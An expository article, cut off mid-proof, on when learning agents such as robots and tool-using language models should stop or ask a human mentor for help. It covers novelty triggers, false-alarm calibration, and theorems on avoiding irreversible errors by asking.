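# When an agent should stop or ask for help: on reaching an unfamiliar state, or before its plans lead there

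## Two moments at which an agent can stop or ask

In artificial intelligence and robotics, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation, chooses an action and observes the result. Robot arms, self-driving cars and language models that run commands on a computer are all agents. Most agents learn how to act from examples or practice, and they are dependable mainly in situations that resemble what they learned from. Sooner or later they meet situations that don't. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write that autonomous robots inevitably meet situations that nobody can list in advance, and that they cannot count on a human supervisor to resolve each one.

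One remedy is to let the agent stop or ask a person for help. An agent that asks all the time is of little use, so it needs a rule, called a trigger, for when to stop or ask. A reactive trigger applies when the agent's current state is unfamiliar. An anticipatory trigger applies when the agent's plans will probably lead to an unfamiliar state. The difference is mostly one of convenience if the agent can always turn back, but if it can't, it may have made the decision that mattered several steps before it reaches an unfamiliar state.

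### States, actions and errors that nobody can undo

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment. For a car, this includes its position and speed, the road and the traffic. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. When the next state depends only on the present state and action, plus chance, the system is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in this field.

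To judge a policy by its future, we have to decide how much the distant future counts. The usual method is to use a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, which gives an event t steps ahead the weight γ^t. With γ = 0.99, an event 100 steps ahead keeps 37% of its weight, and one 500 steps ahead keeps less than 1%. The discount factor therefore effectively sets how far ahead an anticipatory trigger looks. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) offers another interpretation, in which 1 − γ is the agent's chance at each step of permanently entering a "death" state where nothing more happens.

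A mentor is a person or trusted policy that the agent can ask to choose the action. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show why an agent might need one. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, the agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes them. Most learning algorithms would try both and keep the better one, which fails here because an agent that tries the bad action can never leave Hell. This is an irreversible error, an action whose harm no later action can undo. A self-driving car, for example, cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. A mentor who knows which action is which solves the problem, but only if the agent asks before it acts, because no advice can help it once it is in Hell.

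The point of no return is the last state from which the agent can still avoid a given outcome, and it usually comes before the outcome itself. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) make this precise with control theory's distinction between the failure set and the unsafe set. The failure set contains the states in which something has already gone wrong. The unsafe set is larger and contains every state from which the system will fail whatever it does. A car heading for a wall ten metres away at motorway speed is already in the unsafe set, even though it hasn't hit anything.

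### What makes a state unfamiliar

A trigger for asking for help should respond to uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, not from chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about the model, its parameters or the range in which it holds, which more data or better modelling can in principle reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process that produces the data, which more data will not reduce within the chosen modelling framework. For example, after a million throws of a fair die, the next throw is as uncertain as ever, and a mentor can't predict it any better than the agent can.

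A safety filter that doesn't separate chance from ignorance can make a robot hesitate more without making it much safer. Seo and colleagues simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack, with a filter that replaced actions it scored as too risky or too uncertain. The robot ran out of time in 28% of runs when the filter used a measure that combined chance and ignorance, and in 8% when it used a measure of epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) alone. The failure rates were close, at 18% and 20%.

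The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two schools. One defines aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model in a chosen class cannot predict. The other objects that a richer class might predict some of it, in which case that part was never irreducible.

More data does not always reduce ignorance. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a world with two regions. All the training data come from one region, where outcomes are coin flips. In the other region, a hidden bit fixes the outcome. A single observation from the second region would reveal the bit, but no number of observations from the first would, even though the uncertainty about it is ignorance. Practice in familiar places may therefore never prepare an agent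 for an unfamiliar one. The agent has to learn about the unfamiliar place by visiting it or by asking someone who already knows, and if a visit might be irreversible, its remaining option is to ask the mentor.

Novelty is how far a state or state-action pair is from the agent's experience. There are two common ways to measure it.

The more direct method is to measure distance to past data. In the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, the agent first chooses a default action, then measures the distance from its current state to the nearest state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it asks. This works only if states that are close under the chosen measure call for similar actions. The paper's example is a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good encoding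 would have to place the two far apart. Plaut and colleagues concede that perfect distances would amount to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

The other way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to measure disagreement within an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The models should agree where data are plentiful, but they can differ where data are missing because little constrains their predictions there. Seo and colleagues train five to ten networks to predict the next state. They compute the uncertainty of the pooled prediction and subtract the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions. The difference measures the networks' disagreement and serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

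An ensemble's disagreement can be a badly wrong estimate of its ignorance. Young proves that when training pushes every member towards the same best hedged answer, the disagreement shrinks to zero but the ignorance remains. In an experiment with eight small networks, the estimate fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the true value stayed at 0.368. Young also analyses the opposite case, in which the data leave many models equally good and the disagreement depends on how widely the engineer scattered their starting points. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore some evidence that a state is familiar, but not proof.

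### Four quantities a trigger can use

The simplest quantity a trigger can use is the novelty of the current state. This requires no prediction, so the trigger is purely reactive and fires only after the agent has reached an unfamiliar state.

The novelty of a proposed action is measured for the state and action together, because an agent in a familiar state can still be about to do something it has never done there. Seo and colleagues found a technical reason to prefer this measure when the agent relies on a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. World models tend to predict familiar-looking states even after unfamiliar actions. In one of their illustrations, a simulated car drives into a region absent from the training data, and the model then predicts that the car is back in a safe spot. A check on the predicted state alone would miss the problem. In their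 tests with such a car, balanced accuracy in telling safe states from unsafe ones was 0.77 with a novelty score for states alone and 0.92 with a score for states and actions together.

The other two quantities concern the future. Write n₀ for the novelty of the present step, n₁ for that of the next one, and so on. Future novelty under the current policy, F(s), is then the expected value of

n₀ + γn₁ + γ²n₂ + …

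when the agent starts in state s and carries on as it has been doing. This is policy lookahead. Future novelty under the best available plan, M(s), is the smallest value of the same sum that any policy could achieve from s. This is best-plan lookahead, and it assumes that from now on the agent does its best to stay on known ground. (Some methods use the worst single moment in place of the sum. The logic is the same.)

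M(s) can never exceed F(s), because the current policy is among those that M covers. With equal thresholds, best-plan lookahead therefore raises an alarm only where policy lookahead does too. Where F is high and M is low, the agent is heading somewhere unfamiliar but has an alternative, so it may need only a different plan, not help. Where M is also high, changing the plan won't be enough, because every plan runs through unfamiliar states.

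This makes an alarm from best-plan lookahead rarer and more serious, but it can also make the alarm come too late. M stays low for as long as an escape exists, whether or not the agent intends to use it. A driver drifting towards a cliff edge still has a safe plan available until the last moment. A trigger that checks M only in the current state will fire just after the last chance to escape has passed. To avoid this, the agent can check the state that a proposed action would produce before taking it. The filter of Seo and colleagues does this with a combined measure of known failures and unfamiliar transitions. It predicts the next state and substitutes a fallback action if no good continuation exists from there. In an extended version, the robot halts and requests human help if even the fallback action is too uncertain.

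### Four rooms

The four quantities differ in a small example. An agent moves around a building with rooms A, B, C and D, and it knows A and B well. B has a familiar door back to A and a one-way chute down to C. The only exit from C leads to D, and the agent can't wait in C because the floor slopes. Earlier runs included the chute and ended on arrival in C, so C looks familiar too. No run has reached D. The agent's current policy is to walk from A to B and take the chute.

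A trigger based on the novelty of the current state fires only after the agent has entered the unfamiliar state D. A mentor can still advise the agent on what to do in D, but any harm from entering it has already happened.

A trigger based on the novelty of the proposed action fires in C, when the agent is about to make a move that appears nowhere in its data. That is one step earlier but no more useful, because C has no other way out. If the chute had also been untried, this trigger would have fired in B, in time to help, but only because the unfamiliar step happened to be the one that mattered.

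Policy lookahead can raise an alarm as early as room A if it looks at least three steps ahead. If someone changes the policy so that the agent moves back and forth between A and B, lookahead no longer raises an alarm in A, even though the agent is in the same room.

Best-plan lookahead raises no alarm in A or B, because from either state the agent could stay within A and B. It raises one in C, but by then it is too late. If the lookahead is applied to the proposed action instead, it raises an alarm in B, when the agent proposes the chute. This is the last alarm that can help, because B is the point of no return for D.

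The alarm in A leaves plenty of time, but it may be unnecessary, because the agent might have changed its mind in B. The alarm at the top of the chute interrupts only when something is at stake, but it leaves no room for delay. It suits an agent that can wait in B while the mentor thinks, but not a car that needs distance to brake. All four triggers respond to unfamiliarity rather than danger, and D may be harmless.

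### Thresholds, and how false alarms pile up

Using any of these quantities as a trigger requires a cutoff. A false alarm is a stop or request for help in a run that would have gone well without it. Even a cutoff that only one ordinary step in a thousand exceeds can cause frequent false alarms over long runs. If steps were independent, the chance of at least one alarm in 1,000 ordinary steps would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an alarm rate of about 0.005% per step.

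Real steps are not independent, and the dependence can raise or lower the share of runs that are interrupted. High scores on 0.1% of steps may interrupt only one run in a thousand if they all fall in the same few runs, or every run if each contains exactly one. The rate per step is therefore a very poor guide to the rate per run, which is what the person who answers the calls will notice.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, measured how often a naive stopping rule ends good runs, meaning those that would have reached a correct answer. They tested language-model agents that use tools to answer questions. After every step, a second model estimated the probability that the run would end in a correct answer, and the rule stopped the run if that probability fell below 0.4. The hope was to stop at most 40% of good runs, but on one set of questions the rule stopped 60% of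 them. This happened partly because the rule checks each run repeatedly, and partly because a cutoff of 0.4 on the probability of success does not limit the false-alarm rate (the share of good runs stopped) to 40%, even when the probabilities are accurate. Sadhuka and colleagues construct a case in which a single check with a cutoff of 0.01 rejects about half of all good runs.

The standard remedy comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive thresholds from ranks, and it treats the whole run as the unit. With 99 runs that went well and a false-alarm allowance of 5%, the method records the highest score in each run and uses the 95th smallest of these peaks as the threshold. If a new run of the same kind also goes well, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among the 100 peaks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of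 an alarm anywhere in the run is exactly 5%. *In-Ride Alcohol-Impairment Detection in E-Scooterists with False-Alarm Control* (2026) gives this argument for a monitor that should not flag sober riders. In general, with K calibration runs and an allowance α, the threshold is the peak of rank (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up.

The argument makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, and ties only make it more cautious. It requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that steps within a run are not exchangeable, so its guarantee, too, is about whether an alarm occurs at any point in a new successful run.

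*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the method of peaks with an alternative that gives each step its own threshold and an equal share of the allowance. The alternative is also valid but needs much more data. With 1,000 steps and a total allowance of 5%, each step gets 0.005%, so the rank formula requires at least 19,999 calibration runs, while the method of peaks can work with 19.

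*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls setting the threshold from each run's peak score simple but conservative, because one noisy moment in a good run raises the threshold for every moment of every later run. Seo and colleagues found that thresholds set this way let too many unfamiliar transitions through, so they replaced each run's peak with a high quantile of its scores, typically the 95th percentile. Their guarantee is weaker because it allows 5% of the steps in an ordinary run to exceed the threshold. If the robot stopped at each of these steps, it could stop 50 times in a run of 1,000 steps.

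The 5% is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. An engineer has only one set, and with 99 runs the true rate for that set is typically a couple of percentage points above or below 5%. Sadhuka and colleagues offer a stricter rule for an engineer who wants to be, say, 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 5%. Their formula moves the threshold from the 95th smallest peak to the 98th, and the engineer would need at least 59 runs to set a threshold at all.

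*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) fits its thresholds to normal runs alone, so nobody has to collect failures first. According to the paper, changing surroundings, worn hardware and drifting sensors all weaken the guarantee. As normal runs change in these ways, they start to set off false alarms.

A 5% allowance for false alarms is a share of the good runs, not of the alarms, so most alarms may still be false. Suppose that 10 runs in 1,000 would fail and that the trigger catches 8 of them. It will also fire in about 50 of the 990 good runs, so about six alarms in seven are needless. The calibration also doesn't guarantee that the trigger will catch those 8. A threshold set at infinity, for example, produces no false alarms because the trigger never fires. The guarantee doesn't depend on where an alarm occurs either, so an alarm in room D satisfies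 it as well as one in room B.

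## Asking when the current state is unfamiliar: what can be proved

A calibrated threshold limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent asks in time to prevent an irreversible error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves such guarantees for one kind of reactive trigger, used by an agent that only has to survive. A later paper by Plaut and colleagues, which includes the "Heaven or Hell" problem, extends them to agents that must also earn a high reward. In both papers the trigger depends only on the present state, the action the agent is about to take and the mentor's past answers, not on any forecast.

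### Survival as a product of chances

At each step the agent observes a state and either acts by itself or asks the mentor, who names the action they would take there. An action's payoff is the chance of getting through the step without a catastrophe (an irreversible error), given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs of all the steps gives the agent's chance of completing the whole run without a catastrophe.

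The agent never observes these payoffs. A driver who speeds and gets home safely does not learn whether the risk was one in a hundred or one in a million. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor's answers.

Regret is how far the agent falls short of the mentor. In the 2024 model, it is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's, both calculated for the states the agent meets. The aim is for both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps T grows.

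Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per step approach zero, which is far too weak when mistakes can be catastrophic. An agent with a 1% risk of catastrophe per step has a roughly 10^-44 chance of surviving 10,000 steps. Cutting the risk to 0.1% makes the average ten times better, but if the agent then runs for a million steps, its chance of survival is even smaller.

### Why a few questions are not enough in general

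In their first theorem, Plaut and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that asks a mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero as runs get longer. They prove that in some worlds this agent's chance of catastrophe approaches 100%, even though the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe.

In the proof, each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The proof divides the interval into f equal sections and tosses a coin for each section to decide which action is right there. The right action has a payoff of 1. The wrong action also has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section, but its payoff falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. The constant L limits how fast the risk can change from one state to the next. Since both actions have the same payoff at the edges, every combination of coin tosses stays within that limit, and an answer in one section gives no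 information about the others.

Suppose that T = 1,000,000, f = 10,000 and L = 1, and that the agent asks 100 questions. It learns the right action in at most 100 sections and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, 1 in 40,000 on average and 1 in 20,000 at worst. But the agent guesses wrong about half the time, so it takes this risk on about 500,000 steps. Its chance of survival is about e^(-500,000/40,000) = e^-12.5, or four in a million.

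The proof sets the number of sections to the geometric mean of the number of questions and the number of steps, which is 10,000 for 100 questions and a million steps. If there were very few sections, the agent could ask once in each. If there were as many sections as steps, each wrong action would do so little harm that even an agent that always chose wrongly would survive with a probability of at least about 61%.

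The theorem holds even if the agent knows in advance every state it will visit, so looking ahead wouldn't be enough. The agent would still not know what to do in those states, and it can learn that only by asking.

The theorem relies on a mentor whose behaviour can become more complex as runs get longer. To get a positive result, the authors assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity for policies with two actions is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of states on which policies in the class can produce every combination of actions. For example, a doctor's policy might be to treat every patient whose blood pressure exceeds some cutoff. The class of all such policies has VC dimension 1 because, given two patients, no cutoff leads the doctor to treat only the one with the lower pressure.

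If the VC dimension is finite, the positive results also require that the states not be too concentrated. At every step, no set of states may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed distribution. This condition is unnecessary if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity, is finite, but that dimension is infinite even for the doctors with cutoffs.

### Local generalization

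A mentor with a simple policy is not enough either. Suppose the payoff is 1 when the agent does what the mentor would do and 0 otherwise, so a single mismatch is fatal. In 2024 Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent that rarely asks for help cannot reliably avoid catastrophe under these payoffs, even if the mentor's policy belongs to a class with finite VC dimension.

Their remedy is an assumption called local generalization. Write m(s) for the mentor's action in state s and μ(s, a) for the payoff of action a in state s. Then for any two states s and s′,

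|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

Both payoffs are for state s, the first for the mentor's action there and the second for an action borrowed from s′. If L = 1 and the states are 0.01 apart, borrowing the action changes the chance of surviving the step by at most one percentage point. The two states need not be equally dangerous. A narrow bridge may be much riskier than the road just before it, but if "drive straight on" is right on the road, it must be nearly right on the bridge too.

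If the mentor always picks the safest action, the assumption follows from a more familiar one, that each action's payoff changes only gradually from state to state. The agent needs to know only the distance from its current state to the nearest relevant state in its record. It doesn't have to know L, or how to describe states so that the assumption holds.

### The distance rule

In the later paper by Plaut and colleagues, a default algorithm proposes an action by trying to predict what the mentor would do. The agent then applies the distance rule described earlier. It asks if the nearest recorded state in which the mentor chose that action is farther than a threshold ε from the current state. If the record holds no such state, the distance counts as infinite. If the agent asks, it takes the mentor's action and adds the state and the answer to the record. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

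In the Heaven or Hell problem the record starts out empty, so the agent asks before its first move and goes to Heaven.

The rule counts an action as familiar only if the mentor has chosen it in a nearby state. Suppose a car is in almost exactly the situation in which the mentor once braked, but the default algorithm proposes to accelerate. The agent asks for help, even though it has been in nearly the same state before, because the nearest state in which the mentor accelerated is far away.

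The default algorithm can be any method that predicts the mentor well enough. The paper's version gives a weight to each of a finite number of candidate policies and picks an action at random, where each action's probability is the share of the total weight held by the candidates that would take it. To train this algorithm, the agent also asks the mentor routine questions at random moments, whether or not the state is familiar. After each one, the candidates that disagree with the mentor lose 63% of their weight relative to the others.

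The default algorithm limits the number of mistakes (steps on which its proposal differs from the mentor's action), and the distance rule limits the harm of each one. If the agent acts without asking, the mentor has chosen the same action in a state within distance ε of the current one, so by local generalization a mistake adds at most Lε to the risk. The total extra risk is therefore at most Lε times the number of mistakes.

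The distance rule also doesn't ask too often. If the agent asks when its proposal was right, the state must be more than ε away from every earlier state where it did the same and got the same answer, because otherwise it would have found that earlier state in its record and not asked. A bounded region can hold only a limited number of points that far apart, so the number of these questions is limited for each answer. Questions asked when the proposal was wrong can't outnumber the mistakes, which the default algorithm already limits.

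### What the guarantee costs

A smaller ε makes each mistake less harmful but leads to more questions. For states with n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and the expected number of routine questions to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Apart from constant factors, this gives the bounds

extra risk ≤ L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

questions ≤ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ)

where d is the VC dimension of the mentor's class and Dⁿ is the expected nth power of the greatest distance between two visited states. The threshold depends on T, so an agent built for a longer run has to be stricter from the start.

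Take n = 1 and T = 10^8, and leave out the constants, the logarithm and the expressions in brackets. The agent asks a million routine questions, which is 1% of steps. The default algorithm makes about 100 mistakes. With ε = 0.0001, each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total is 0.01. The main factor in the regret bound and the share of steps with a question are always the same number, T^(−1/(2n+2)), and it gets much worse as the dimension rises:

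| Dimension n | Threshold ε at T = 10^8 | Regret factor and share of steps with a question at T = 10^8 | Steps needed to bring both down to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 10^44 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 10^404 |

With ten dimensions, the agent still asks on 43% of steps after a hundred million steps, because it has to cover the space with answers, and the number needed in n dimensions grows like (1/ε)ⁿ. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the theorem is of no practical use for a robot that measures distances between raw images. The theorem might help if a good encoding reduced each image to a few numbers.

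The figures in the table are also optimistic because they leave out the logarithm, which is about 18 at T = 10^8. Including it raises the regret figure for one dimension from 0.01 to about 0.18, even with d = 1. For ten dimensions the figure rises to about 8, which is useless as a limit because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

Most of the questions are routine. With one dimension, the agent asks a million of them, compared with about 10,000 prompted by the distance rule. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on a mentor who is also willing to answer questions about familiar states.

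For states on a line, Plaut and colleagues described a reactive rule in 2024 that needs no routine questions. The agent divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor what to do when it first enters each one, and repeats that answer whenever it returns. After using an interval a set number of times, the agent cuts it in half and asks again in any half that has no answer yet. This helps it find places where the mentor's action changes within an interval.

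The bounds for this rule have explicit constants. Suppose that the mentor uses a single cutoff, states lie between 0 and 1, L = 1 and T = 10^8. If the intervals start at a length of 0.00001 and the agent halves them after 1,000 uses, it asks on at most 0.5% of steps, and its chance of survival is at most four percentage points below the mentor's. These bounds hold for any order of states, including one chosen to make the agent do badly.

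### From survival to high reward

The results so far compare the agent with the mentor on the states that the agent meets. This comparison is reasonable when actions don't influence later states. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case, in which an agent labels random queries by either guessing or calling an expert, with a penalty for each call. In a Markov decision process, the comparison can hide the worst mistakes. An agent that has gone to Hell does as well there as the mentor would, because every action in Hell is equally bad.

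Plaut and colleagues therefore use a stricter comparison for environments where some actions can't be undone. The mentor and the agent start from the same distribution of states and run separately for T steps, and regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

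The paper proves that any algorithm with a guarantee for survival also has one for this kind of regret, without any change to the algorithm. If R bounds the total extra risk in every world that satisfies the assumptions, the regret in reward is at most (T + 1)R. This is the third reduction in the paper. The first turns a learner that sees every answer into one that asks only sometimes, and the second adds the distance rule.

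The proof introduces a hypothetical quantity, the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states. Adding and subtracting it splits the regret in two:

state-based regret = (mentor's actions in the mentor's states) − (mentor's actions in the agent's states)

action-based regret = (mentor's actions in the agent's states) − (agent's actions in the agent's states)

An agent in Hell has no further action-based regret, since the mentor couldn't do better there. Its whole loss is state-based, because it is in the wrong place.

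The proof bounds both parts using the fact that the agent never observes payoffs. Its behaviour is the same whatever the payoffs are, so the survival guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, and a convenient one can be chosen afterwards to suit the proof. For action-based regret, the payoff is the reward, so this part is at most R.

State-based regret is harder to analyze. For any set of states, such as those from which Heaven is still within reach, the mentor and the agent each have some chance of being in the set at time t. Let Δₜ be the largest difference between the mentor's chance and the agent's over all sets. It starts at zero, and each step can increase it only by as much as taking the agent's action instead of the mentor's in the same state lowers the chance of landing in some set.

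The proof now uses the chance that the next state lies in the set as the payoff. Over the whole run, the gap Δₜ then grows by a sum of extra risks. The survival guarantee limits this sum to R, so Δₜ never exceeds R. Since the reward per step is at most 1, the agent loses at most R per step by being in worse states than the mentor, or at most TR over the run.

This step requires local generalization for transitions as well as payoffs. Using the mentor's action from a nearby state must not change the probability of any set of next states by more than L times the distance between the two states. With the same simplifications as in the table, the average reward lost per step at T = 10^8 is 0.01 in one dimension and 0.43 in ten.

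If each of the agent's actions has almost the same immediate effects as the mentor's, and the small differences add up to little over the whole run, the agent's distribution over states stays close to the mentor's. The agent then keeps nearly all the options the mentor would have kept, and the proof doesn't require calculating the long-run value of any state.

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) studies a different kind of help, which does involve the future. The agent specifies a policy and receives rollouts, which are samples of what happens under that policy. In a large class of worlds with irreversible dynamics, the algorithm has regret of order √T and requests only about log T steps of rollouts. For T = 10^8, √T is 10,000 and log T is about 18, ignoring constants in both bounds.

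Those numbers are much better than the ones in the table, but they hold under narrower conditions. Plaut and colleagues point out that the method assumes a finite number of states, so in a long enough run an agent could ask about every state. They also noted in 2024 that the bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both regret and the number of rollouts grow in proportion to T.

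### Why the agent does not have to look ahead

In the building with four rooms, a trigger based on the novelty of the current state fires only in D, after the agent has gone down the one-way chute from B. The distance rule can fire in B, because its record contains only the mentor's choices. Although the agent knows the chute well from earlier runs, it asks before going down if the mentor has never chosen the chute near B.

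If the mentor has chosen the chute, the agent takes it. In C and D, the agent does what the mentor would do, asking first if it has no suitable answer for that room. It never needs a forecast, because the mentor has already taken into account whatever they know about the rooms below. The agent may have to ask a question in an unfamiliar room, but being there doesn't put it in danger.

This argument requires a mentor whom the agent can reach in every state. Suppose D has two identical doors, one leading outside and the other to a deep shaft, and the agent's radio works only in A and B. The mentor knows which door is which, so they may reasonably choose the chute when the agent asks in B. The agent follows the advice, arrives in D and has to guess. The chute is safe for the mentor but not for an agent that can't ask for help in D. To avoid this, the agent has to notice in B that its plan leads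 to a state where it won't know what to do and can't ask.

The answer must also arrive before the agent has to act. In both papers' models, the agent sees the state, decides whether to ask, receives the answer and then chooses an action, and the environment doesn't change in the meantime. If an answer takes three steps to arrive and the agent can't pause, the agent has to predict where it will be and ask three steps early.

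Finally, the guarantees only compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor would take the chute and then open the wrong door, an agent that does the same has no regret. In 2024 Plaut and colleagues argued that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application if there isn't one. An agent that has to be safer than its mentor can't rely on imitation and needs its own way to judge where actions lead. Looking ahead is the obvious candidate. Some Bayesian agents can earn more reward than their mentor, but they too depend on the mentor's actions being safe.

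In this model, looking ahead is necessary for safety only if at least one of these conditions fails. In practice they often fail, because people sleep, radio links drop, and a car at motorway speed can't wait for advice.

Even where all of them hold, looking ahead could save the mentor some work. The theorem limits the total number of questions but not how they are spread over time, and an agent with an empty record asks most at the beginning. If one route leads through a large unfamiliar region and a slightly longer one avoids it, an agent that compares the two, which the distance rule can't do, could avoid hundreds of questions.

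### Limits of the theorems

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it requires too much computation. The default algorithm keeps a weight for every candidate policy, and the proof allows for up to (41T)^d candidates. With T = 10^8 and d = 2, that limit is more than 10^19.

The agent also starts with no data and learns only by asking. The authors expect that an initial data set would considerably reduce the number of questions, because the mentor would not have to cover the whole space. They say later work might also relax the assumptions that the agent knows which class the mentor's policy belongs to and that it observes the state completely. The second assumption is a strong one for a robot. A street with a child hidden behind a parked van can look the same to a car's cameras as an empty street, and the measured distance between the two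 is then zero.

The authors suggest that an agent without a mentor might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. Their example is a person who becomes more careful about food after a serious case of food poisoning. Neither of their models includes such warnings.

Errors in measuring distance are perhaps the most serious problem. In the one-dimensional example, about 100 mistakes add at most 0.0001 each to the risk. If a faulty measure places an unfamiliar state within ε of the record when the true distance is 0.5, a single mistake can add up to 0.5, which is 50 times the maximum total for all the others. Looking further ahead with the same measure wouldn't help, because the state would seem just as familiar in a forecast.

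## Asking when no plan looks safe: Bayesian agents with a mentor

The distance rule ignores what an action leads to. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers this. It compares whole plans under every theory of the world that it still considers plausible, and it asks the mentor for help when every plan could turn out to be worthless. The results are about a mathematically idealized agent with unlimited computing power, which no one could run as a program.

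### The worst world the agent can't rule out

The agent starts with a list of world models, which may be infinite. Each model gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any history. Each also has a weight, which is the agent's degree of belief in it, and the weights add up to 1. After every step the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each weight by the probability its model gave to the latest observation and reward, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1 again. The theorems require the true world model to be on the list.

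A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. The agent ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. For each possible policy, it calculates the expected discounted reward under each of these models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes the lowest figure as the policy's worst-case value. The agent plans to follow the policy with the highest worst-case value.

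Suppose an agent in room B of the four-room building has three theories about D, the room it has never entered. It has earned 0.4 per step so far, and its discount factor is 0.99.

| Theory about D | Weight | Value of taking the chute | Value of staying in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Moderate reward | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| No reward, for ever | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.4 |

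The chute is worth about 0.85 on average, so an agent that maximizes expected reward takes it. With β = 0.95, the first two theories are enough to exceed β, so the chute's worst-case value is 0.5 and the agent still takes it. With β = 0.99, the agent has to include the third theory, so it stays. The 0.004 is the single reward it would collect on reaching C.

### Two conditions for asking

A pessimistic agent doesn't experiment, so it could miss a good policy forever. Cohen and Hutter therefore let the mentor do the experimenting. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world model according to the weights, and a mentor model from a separate weighted list. It calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. If the result exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own plan by more than a random positive amount, the agent asks, and the mentor chooses the action.

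In the paper's example, the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the agent has a 20% chance of asking when the gap is 0.4. The gap can't be larger than 1, so this comparison never gives the agent more than a 50% chance of asking.

The other condition, the zero condition, is that every policy has a worst-case value of zero. When it holds, the agent always asks. To make this rare, Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some small positive number, so a reward of zero exists only in the agent's theories. They prove that the zero condition then holds only finitely many times.

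### Doing as well as the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, any shortfall in the agent's performance relative to the mentor's shrinks to zero. If the mentor's policy stayed clearly better, the comparison would keep leading the agent to ask for help. The agent would then see enough of the mentor's behaviour for all the theories in its set to give the same estimate of what that behaviour earns, and it could adopt the policy itself. For the same reason, the probability of asking approaches zero.

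The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however close β is to 1, unlike an agent that only imitates its mentor.

These guarantees are weaker than they may sound. They don't include a rate of convergence, so they don't limit the number of questions the agent asks in a run of any given length. For example, if the probability of asking falls like 1/t, it approaches zero, but the expected number of questions still grows without limit. The guarantees also compare the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current state, so even an agent in Hell satisfies the theorem.

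### Respecting precedent

In their safety result, Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause a given event unless the mentor has already caused it. An event here is any set of histories that end with an action, such as all those in which the agent has just stepped into D. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, as long as some program could check for it within the time and memory limits that define the agent's list of world models.

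The proof uses a doomsday model, which agrees with the true world until the event E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Because the two make identical predictions before E, Bayes' rule doesn't change the ratio of their weights until then. Here c_E denotes this ratio, and w denotes the initial weight of the true world.

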